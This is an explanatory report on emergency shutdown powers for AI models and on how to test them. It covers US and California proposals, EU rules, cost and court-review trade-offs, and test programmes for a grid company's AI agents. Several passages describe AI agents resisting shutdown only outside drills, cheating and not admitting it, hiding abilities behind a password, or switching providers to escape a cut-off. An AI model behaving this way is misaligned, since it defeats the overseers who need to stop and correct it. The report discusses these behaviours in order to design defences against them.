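Newsom presented the resulting recommendations on 18 November. They would let the state order an immediate stop if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of a model. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* says the power is for cases where the company refuses to contain its own system.

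California's proposal sets more detailed limits than Lieu's bill. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. The state's emergency services office would investigate after every order and update its safety guidance.

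Developers of large AI systems would also have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes a requirement for "verified" shutdown protocols. Licensed outside organisations would turn the state's standards into tests, run them with access to the models, and give regulators their unredacted findings. Lieu's bill provides for an audit after an order, but doesn't itself require a company to prove beforehand that its shutdown works. Testing before an order is needed is more useful, because there is still time to fix whatever fails.

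The verifiers need to be independent for this to work. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies because they want to keep working with them. The recommendations suggest that the state could assign auditors instead of letting companies hire them. The recommendations would also shorten the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours. Lieu's bill would allow 15 days.

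None of this is law yet. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reported on 26 November that Newsom's administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office. The legislature returns on 7 December.

| Measure | Who decides to stop | What justifies the stop | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 directive | Commerce Department | National security; no published finding | Model back worldwide on 1 July |
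| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | A listed incident has occurred | In committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Senate) | The company | The company's own judgement | Quick vote blocked on 16 September |
| Frontier Act | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced in July |
| California recommendations | State officials | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or serious risk of lost control | Draft legislation in November |

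### Europe, Korea and the wider gap

The EU AI Act gives the task of stopping an AI system mainly to those who use it. Under Article 14(4)(e), the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a safe state. Article 26(5) requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to suspend use if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must also inform the supplier and the authorities without undue delay.

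Article 14 therefore provides the means to stop a system, and Article 26 requires the deployer to use it. If the grid company's agents count as high-risk, the company would have to suspend them without waiting for an official. But a deployer can stop only its own use. If the same model is causing harm at fifty companies, each has to notice the danger and act, unless the supplier or a regulator intervenes.

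Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services. Perez surveyed forty instruments, including this one, from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found only seven with binding requirements about stopping. None of the forty fully explains how the parties should coordinate a stop or what they must preserve. The American state laws he examined mostly require companies to report, assess or disclose risks, and give nobody the power to interrupt a running system.

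### Should a company or an official decide?

The main argument for a government power is that a company pays for a stop but may not have to pay for all the harm the stop prevents. Suppose an alarm indicates a fault in a model, and stopping the model would cost its developer $30 million and its customers $20 million. If the fault is real, it would do $1 billion of harm, of which the developer would have to pay $100 million. Stopping is worthwhile for the developer only if the chance that the fault is real exceeds 30% ($30 million divided by $100 million). When everyone's costs are counted, stopping is worthwhile if that chance exceeds 5% ($50 million divided by $1 billion). Between 5% and 30%, an official could order a stop that the company has a financial reason to avoid.

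Competition adds to the problem, since a developer that stops may lose customers to one that doesn't. *Piros gombot akarnak az AI-hoz, Amerikában már törvénybe is foglalnák* (2026), in the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság, notes that company control would leave the final safeguard to firms racing each other to build more powerful models. Rep. Ted Lieu argues for "clear authority and process", according to his office.

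But officials don't bear the full cost of their decisions either. A minister who expects to be blamed for a disaster but pays nothing for a stop might act on an alarm with only a 1% chance of being real. In the same example, that stop would cost $50 million and prevent $10 million of harm on average. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a kill switch used too aggressively, or without clear standards, could itself cause disruption and economic harm.

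A government could also misuse its power to order a stop, either to punish a company that criticised it or to help a competitor. Public pressure might push it to act after a frightening news story, and lobbying might stop it from acting when it should. Publishing the evidence makes the worst cases easier to expose. If publishing it would show attackers how to exploit a flaw, a judge or an independent technical panel could examine it in private.

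An official's lack of technical knowledge is harder to fix during an emergency. The official may not know that stopping a model leaves customers' programs running, or that a company can't separate its users by nationality. The company's engineers know these things, so the law could give them half an hour to propose a narrower measure that would be equally effective. If they didn't answer, the official's order would take effect, so the company couldn't use the consultation to block it.

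Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers haven't made clear who would use the switch, what it would shut off or when that would be justified. Joint authority is one possible answer. But as with the grid's keyholders, either side could block a stop if both had to approve it, and either could cause a wrongful stop if one approval were enough. A reasonable compromise would let either side order a short pause and require a court or an independent panel to approve a longer one.

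The risk of a wrongful stop grows as more governments acquire the power to order one. If ten governments each had an independent 2% chance of ordering a wrongful stop in a year, there would be an 18% chance of at least one. Each order might apply only to one country's users, but the June case showed that an order about some users can cut off all users. A developer could limit the damage by preparing, before an emergency, to separate its customers by country.

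### The minimum standard

A legal requirement can also become a standard that nobody tries to exceed. Lieu's bill would require a company to carry out certain steps "as soon as practicable" after an order, but sets no deadline in minutes. A developer that needs six hours to shut down a model could claim to meet the same rule as one that needs five minutes, and the faster developer would have spent more on its system for no legal benefit.

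The objection is a reason to write a better standard. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told ITPro that a kill switch wouldn't address every risk but would help set an emergency baseline. A regulator could publish how long each developer's shutdown took in tests, so customers such as the grid company could choose the faster one. Since Lieu's bill calls for new rules every year, officials could also tighten the limit as the best companies improve.

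### Court review before or after the stop

Requiring a judge to approve an order first delays a needed stop, while having the judge review it afterwards leaves a wrongful stop in place until the ruling. Suppose a dangerous model does $10 million of harm an hour, a hearing takes six hours, and a wrongful stop would cost $100 million before a court could lift it. The table gives the average cost of each approach, assuming that the judge always reaches the right answer.

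| Chance that the order is justified | Review first | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | $42 million | $30 million |
| 30% | $18 million | $70 million |

It is better to review a stop order after it takes effect if the evidence is strong, and beforehand if it is weak. California's requirement of compelling evidence therefore suits an order that takes effect at once. The June directive would have been better suited to a same-day hearing, since nobody had publicly identified any harm in progress.

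A government order could also expire. An official might be able to stop a model for 72 hours, after which it could resume unless a judge extended the order. The government would have to bring its evidence to court promptly, whereas under Lieu's bill the company has to start the challenge. The model shouldn't restart automatically when the order expires, because the developer may have its own reasons to keep it off.

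### Models abroad and public weights

A government can give orders to a company in its jurisdiction, but an AI agent may not depend on that company. In *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*, the law professor Thinh Nguyen explains that an agent's code, apart from the model, can be as short as 20 to 30 lines and can run almost anywhere. If OpenAI cut off access, the agent could switch to Anthropic, then to a model on another company's cloud, and finally to a Chinese model. Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet could guarantee that a kill switch works.

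That is true of a determined agent with copies in unknown places, but many emergencies are less extreme. Closing the grid company's gateway, for example, still works if the agents switch to another model.

The case for ordering a single developer to stop is weaker if people can switch to other models. In the earlier example, a stop was worthwhile above a 5% chance of real danger because it would prevent $1 billion of harm. If 80% of that harm would continue through other models, the stop would prevent only $200 million, and the threshold would rise to 25%. Anthropic's point in June that other public models had comparable abilities was therefore relevant, though it didn't show that Fable 5 was safe.

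An order to the developer is even less effective when a model's weights are public, because the developer can remove the original file and stop its own service but can't recall copies people have already downloaded. Lieu's bill applies to companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar, so a developer that only publishes weights might not be covered. If five unrelated companies each earned $400 million from hosting such a model, none would reach the bill's $500 million threshold, although together they would earn $2 billion. The Secretary would have to consider how companies release weights when updating the bill's definitions.

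Governments would then need to act on cloud companies, data centres and networks, or ask the services under attack to block the agent. Perez proposes emergency authority over this infrastructure and a duty to maintain the means of stopping an agent at every site where that is possible. Such a power covers more models but also affects more bystanders. Acting on equipment in another country requires that country's cooperation. Governments would do better to arrange this beforehand by exchanging duty officers' telephone numbers and agreeing what evidence each will accept.

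### What a government order would do to the grid

Under Lieu's bill, an order would go to the model's developer, since the grid company doesn't sell the technology. The developer would have to notify the grid company "to the extent practicable", so the notice could come after the model had stopped. The agents' last instructions and sales would remain in place, as they would after a power cut at the developer's data centres.

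The grid company should therefore treat the sudden loss of the model as a reason to pause. If the model didn't answer for two minutes, the gateway would close, tell the stations to discard their remaining instructions, and hand control to the standby software. The company's contract could also require the developer to warn the control room before carrying out any government order, unless the order forbids a warning or the delay would be dangerous.

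The energy regulator's duty officer is already a keyholder and can pause the agents without going through the developer. If only the grid's use of the model is dangerous, officials should try this first, because it stops the agents in a safe order and doesn't affect the developer's other customers. An order to the developer makes sense when the model itself is dangerous. The energy regulator should then get the warning at the same time as the developer, so that human schedulers have time to reach their desks.

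## Test the mechanism and the people who must use it

The energy regulator's duty officer can pause the grid agents but may never have used the key. If the login has expired or a cable to the gateway has come loose, nobody will notice until someone tests the stop or needs it, because the agents schedule electricity just as well without a working stop. OpenAI learned of such a fault on 20 September 2026, when a training run that it expected to halt automatically kept going.

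Even equipment built only to stop something can fail. Willis Towers Watson's *how to ensure critical element dependability?* cites a British study in which about 180 emergency shutdown valves on offshore pipelines failed over seven years, two thirds of them during tests.

### How often to test

Suppose faults arise at random at an average rate of λ a year and stay hidden until the next test, which finds and repairs all of them. At time t after a test, the chance that the device is broken is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. The chance therefore climbs from zero to about λT just before the next test, T years later, and its average is half of that:

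$$\text{average chance of failure on demand} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \left(1-e^{-\lambda t}\right)dt \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

In *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, Lundteigen and Rausand derive this standard approximation for a single safety device. The table assumes 0.1 faults a year, or one every ten years on average.

| Time between tests | Approximation | Exact average |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.4% | 0.4% |
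| One year | 5% | 4.8% |
| Five years | 25% | 21% |
| Ten years | 50% | 37% |

When a test finds a fault, the device has been broken for, on average, half the time since the previous test. After a failed yearly test, the grid company should therefore check whether anyone tried to use the stop in the previous months.

The formula also assumes that the test can find every fault. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg* (2021), a white paper from a maker of control equipment, gives a version for a test that finds only a share c of them. The rest stay hidden for the device's whole lifetime, L:

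$$\frac{c\,\lambda T}{2} + \frac{(1-c)\,\lambda L}{2}$$

Suppose the grid company sends its gateway a test order every month but never checks whether the power stations discard their waiting instructions. If this monthly test finds 90% of faults and the equipment stays in service for ten years, the average chance of failure is 5.4%, slightly higher than with a complete test once a year. Adding a complete yearly test to the monthly ones lowers it to 0.9%.

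A second stop also helps, if either one is enough on its own. With yearly tests, the chance that both are broken is about 0.8%, assuming that a tenth of faults disable both at once. But repairs also add risk. In one of Lundteigen and Rausand's examples, engineers disconnect two paired devices for a month to repair one of them, which adds nearly sixty times as much to the chance of failure as hidden faults do. The grid company should pause the agents while it repairs the gateway, unless another stop is working.

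### Faults that a regular test misses

The formula suits valves and cables, which wear out. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* explains that it is mainly a measure for hardware, while software can have the same chance of failing each time someone uses it, however old it is. Repeating an identical test does not lower that chance. If the gateway's program fails whenever more than 500 instructions are waiting, it will pass every drill with the usual 360 and fail in an emergency with 600, so the company needs to vary the tests.

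Software updates can also break the stop between tests. If the developer updates the agents every week and each update has a 0.5% chance of breaking the stop, updates cause an average of 0.26 faults a year. Together with the original 0.1, this raises the average chance of failure under monthly testing from 0.4% to 1.5%. Testing each update before it goes live would catch many of these faults.

Another error is to overlook new copies. If the company's list contains ten agents and all ten stop, the drill appears to be a success even if an eleventh is still running. Staff should therefore count agents from the logins that the power stations and the trading platform record. An assessor could also hide ten harmless, labelled copies on the company's servers before a drill. If staff find only eight, they have probably missed some real copies too.

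An agent may also obey a shutdown order in a drill but resist one in an emergency. Perez cites a July 2026 report in which the UK AI Security Institute found that every leading model it tested tried to cheat and none reliably admitted it. He also cites an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a model to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a secret password. An agent could similarly hide its resistance whenever it detects signs of a drill.

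The company can make drills harder to recognise by using the same orders and channels for drills, routine maintenance and emergencies. Even then, fifty stops without resistance show with 95% confidence only that the agents resist fewer than about 6% of similar stops. The company can test the controls better with a conventional program that holds an agent's credentials and is written to try to keep working after the stop. The gateway should block this program whether or not a real agent would behave that way.

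### People who have a stop and don't use it

Working equipment doesn't help if nobody thinks to use it. When the escalator at Davis station trapped Steven McCluskey in February 2026, two people pulled at him briefly and moved on. Perez reports that the first call for help came after about twenty minutes. A transit employee stopped the escalator soon afterwards, so nearly all the delay came before anyone who thought to stop it knew about the accident.

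In July, after the transit authority's campaign, the same escalator caught another rider's clothing. The person ahead pressed the emergency stop and the rider escaped with a hand injury, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026). The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) describes a similar rescue in June, when passers-by stopped an escalator and the trapped person was unhurt.

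These cases illustrate how much a quick response matters, but they don't prove the campaign worked. News coverage of McCluskey's death may have taught riders about the button, and in July another rider happened to be just ahead. The February response may also have been unusual. Perez cites research on public conflicts in several countries, where at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten cases. A better test would compare response times at many stations with and without new signs.

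Training doesn't guarantee that people will use a stop either. About 4% of aircraft approaches are unstable, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017). Pilots abandon only about 3% of those, so 10,000 approaches would include about 400 unstable ones but only about twelve go-arounds. Studies by Airbus and the US Federal Aviation Administration, also cited by the Foundation, put the rate at 2–3%.

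Pilots' reluctance is only part of the explanation. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the project's researchers concluded that the criteria for an unstable approach, and the policies based on them, were no longer realistic. A pilot who has landed safely after many such approaches has reason to doubt the rule. Perez notes that the industry has responded with automatic warnings that pilots find hard to ignore.

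The grid company should therefore record how often keyholders order a pause when a reading crosses the limit in their instructions. If they almost never do, the company should find out whether the limit is too cautious or the keyholders are too hesitant. Changing the limit would fix the first problem, and an automatic pause would help with the second.

### A test programme for the grid

No single test covers both the equipment and the people, so the grid company could combine several.

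| Test | How often | What happens | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component test | Hourly, and before every software update | The gateway receives genuine and forged test orders | Share of genuine orders accepted and forged ones rejected |
| Unannounced keyholder call | Monthly, at varied hours | All five keyholders receive realistic readings and must decide what to do | Time to quorum, and share of correct decisions |
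| Partial live stop | Monthly | Staff pause the agents that control five of the thirty power stations | Share of those agents stopped, and time until their last action |
| Full stop with fallback | Twice a year | Staff stop every agent, and the standby software takes over | Time to a safe state, and electricity not delivered |
| Restart | After each full stop | Keyholders approve the restart, and the agents return in stages | Time to normal service, and old jobs or instructions that reappear |

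The hourly component test can use a test order that travels the normal route but does not close the gateway. Before each update, engineers should also run the test with an order that closes a spare gateway, because a program may report success without doing anything.

Suppose five keyholders are each called twelve times a year and answer 51 of the 60 calls in time, or 85%. This average could hide a serious problem if they answered 42 of the 45 daytime calls but only 9 of the 15 at night. Fifteen calls are too few to estimate the night-time rate precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to five-sixths.

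Drills should also test the decision to stop a valuable system, which is harder than answering the phone. Some drills should simulate an overload and others a broken meter, so the company can measure hesitation and overreaction separately. With twelve drills for every real emergency, a keyholder who assumes that each call is a drill will be right 92% of the time. The company should therefore tell keyholders to treat every call as real, and agree with them on a code word that ends a drill if a real emergency begins.

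In the partial stop, the agents that are still running may take over the stopped agents' work. Staff should check which agents are sending messages to each power station, because steady output doesn't prove that the right ones have stopped. If one of the three agents that should stop keeps running, 67% have stopped, but staff also need to know what the remaining agent can do. An agent with access to the trading platform may be more dangerous than two that can only read meters.

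For the full stop, the company can add up the electricity that customers don't receive. If supply falls 20 MW short for six minutes, they lose 2 MWh. The first full stop should be on a mild afternoon, with human schedulers at their desks. Later drills can move to busier hours. The company should rehearse the coldest evening of the year in a simulator, where a mistake cannot cause a blackout.

The restart drill should include an attempt that ought to fail. Restarting after a shutdown requires three keyholders, so two could approve a restart while staff check that the gateway stays closed. Engineers should also look for scheduled jobs that will run when the agents restart, since an instruction that was safe before the shutdown may no longer be safe.

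### ControlAI's full-service drills

*An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the advocacy group ControlAI, proposes drills that would turn off all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months, with penalties for companies that don't comply. It compares these drills to the hourly test messages sent over the hotline between Washington and Moscow.

The proposal's main strength is that it would test many companies at once. A government facing an emergency might have to stop several developers together, and separate drills wouldn't show whether it could reach them all. Customers who use another developer's model as a backup would also learn that both models can become unavailable at the same time. Gruetzemacher argues that decision-makers are more likely to authorise an emergency shutdown if they know the resulting harm will be manageable, and a successful drill could give them evidence that it will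 be.

However, the hotline is a better precedent for the hourly component test than for a full stop, because a test message checks the channel without interrupting anything. At 0.1 faults a year, testing with a full stop every six months would leave an average 2.5% chance that shutdown fails when needed. Hourly messages would leave almost no chance of failure from faults in the channel itself.

The five-minute drill would also test the standby software for only about two minutes, because the grid's gateway closes after the model has been silent for two minutes and the software then needs up to another minute to take over. The drill would not show whether staff could keep the grid running for a week, or whether a dormant copy of the model would become active the next day.

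During a simultaneous stop, hospitals and power companies might lose service together, and attackers would know exactly when any AI monitoring was off. It would be safer to start with one developer in one region and add other developers and regions only after the smaller drills succeed. The penalties should apply to companies that refuse a drill or hide its results. Fining a company because its stop failed would encourage it to choose an easy test.

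### What a live test is worth

Risknowlogy's *How to decide the proof test frequency?* describes a dilemma for any company with a live process. A full test may interrupt production and lose money, but if the company skips it, it can't be sure the protection works.

Let c be the cost of a full test, r the number of needed stops a year, and H the harm if the stop fails. If full tests take place every T years and λ counts only the faults that other tests can't find, the yearly cost is

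$$\frac{c}{T} + r\,H\,\frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

which is lowest when

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{r\,H\,\lambda}}$$

Suppose component tests find 90% of faults, leaving 0.01 faults a year for the full test to find. The grid needs one stop a year, a failed stop does $50 million of harm, and a full test costs $50,000 with the standby software running. The best interval between full tests is then a little over five months. If each full test also has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $40 million blackout, the average cost of a test rises to $90,000 and the best interval to about seven months. Testing twice a year is reasonable in either case.

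Without the standby software, each full test might cost $2 million, and the best interval between tests would be nearly three years. A good fallback therefore makes both testing and stopping cheaper. If the company considers a full stop too dangerous to test even on a mild afternoon with staff ready, it should make stopping safer before relying on it in an emergency.

### A checklist for an outside assessor

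Companies can choose easy tests and favourable dates, so someone else should check the results. For example, WMSC's *Rhode Island Ave (B04) Escalator Inspection* (2026) records an unannounced visit by the commission that oversees safety on Washington's Metro. The commission chose the station because two customers had reported injuries on the same escalator in May, and it issued its report five days after the visit. An AI assessor could likewise choose the date and start with systems that have had near misses.

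The UK's Health and Safety Executive asks more of sites where a major accident could happen. According to its *Discipline guidance*, a site should explain how often it tests its safety systems and how it chose that interval, and supply examples of its procedures for maintenance and for dealing with faults. California's proposed outside verifiers could ask AI developers for the same things, along with answers to the questions below.

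| Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Does the company know about every agent, job and credential? | Its own list, compared with outside services' records and a search for hidden test copies |
| Can an agent alter its own stop? | An attempt by testers who hold the agent's credentials |
| Can keyholders order a stop in time? | Times from unannounced calls, with nights and holidays listed separately |
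| Does the system reject false orders and accept genuine ones? | Results for forged, repeated and late orders, including during an outage of the signing service |
| What happens if nobody responds? | A drill in which every keyholder stays silent |
| Does the stop work on a system that resists? | A test program that tries to keep running |
| How does the company know that everything has stopped? | Confirmation from power stations, trading platforms and other outside services |
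| Can essential work continue? | Service lost in the last full stop, and how many days the fallback can last |
| Can someone restart the system without permission? | A restart attempt with too few approvals |
| Does the company repair what its tests find? | Dates of faults and repairs, and a repeat of each failed test |

The assessor shouldn't average the answers into a single score, because a company could do well on nine questions and still have an agent that can disable its own shutdown mechanism.

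The assessor should also ask what evidence supports the estimated fault rate. Twelve monthly tests without a fault are weak evidence of a low rate, because a stop that averaged three faults a year would still have about a 5% chance of passing them all. That stop would be broken about 12% of the time despite monthly tests. One company would need decades to measure a low rate. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a component that would pass about 56 yearly tests before one found a fault, while a site with 25 of them could expect a fault about every two years. AI developers could measure fault rates faster by pooling their test results.

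### What frontier developers have published

There is little public evidence that frontier developers run such tests. Perez compared the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with Microsoft's standard for responsible AI and found that no frontier developer's framework provides for halting a model that is already running. He also cites a review of 30 deployed agents, 25 of which had no published results from internal safety tests. Companies may run shutdown drills in private, but outsiders can't judge the drills without seeing the results.

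Most of what outsiders know about real stops comes from incidents. OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop a training run by hand in September 2026, and Anthropic showed in June that it could withdraw two models from every customer. Neither incident can replace a planned test, because each shows how one stop went under one set of conditions, and the company usually decides which details to publish.

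That could change if outside evaluators work inside the companies, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September. OpenAI's Sam Altman committed his company to the same arrangement. Perez notes that these proposals concern the pace of AI development and don't settle how to stop a running system. But evaluators already inside could watch an unannounced drill, time it themselves and publish the result.
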